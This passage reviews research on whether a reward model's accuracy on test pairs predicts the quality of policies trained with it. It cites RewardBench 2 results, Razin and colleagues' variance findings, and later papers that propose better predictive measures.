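Most tests of regularised reward models report accuracy on held-out pairs, which is a weak guide to how well the resulting policies perform. *RewardBench 2* gives benchmark scores and PPO results for eight strong reward models. Their benchmark scores range from 55.5 to 68.5, but the policies trained with them all score between 59.5 and 60.7. The reward model with the lowest benchmark score produced the best policy, and the correlation between benchmark and policy scores is −0.22. There was little difference between the policies to predict, but choosing a reward model by accuracy alone would not have produced a better policy.

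In Razin and colleagues' experiment, accuracy on UltraFeedback pairs correlated at −0.51 with the policy's gain in true reward after one epoch. Reward variance correlated at 0.83 with that gain, and an average of variance and accuracy correlated at 0.94. These figures come from only six reward models, one deliberately flattened, and Razin and colleagues caution that accuracy isn't always negatively related to improvement. They also found that the best reward model for one starting policy wasn't always the best for another.

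How well a reward model's accuracy predicts policy quality depends heavily on the test pairs. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) reports on policies trained with GRPO on 17 reward models. Accuracy on one multilingual benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in policy quality, while accuracy on another, CARE, explained more than 60%. For generative reward models, which write out their reasons, *R-Align* (2026) finds that a score that also checks the reasoning predicts policy quality much better than accuracy alone, with a correlation of 0.947 on one benchmark.

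Accuracy also counts every ranking mistake equally, although many of them can't affect the policy. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) points out that if the reward model overrates a bad response but still scores it below the policy's average, training won't make that response more common. A mistake also matters little if the policy almost never writes the response. The paper therefore proposes a version of accuracy that ignores a ranking mistake when all the worse responses score below the policy's current average. Because this measure depends on the policy, developers have to recalculate it for each policy they plan to train.
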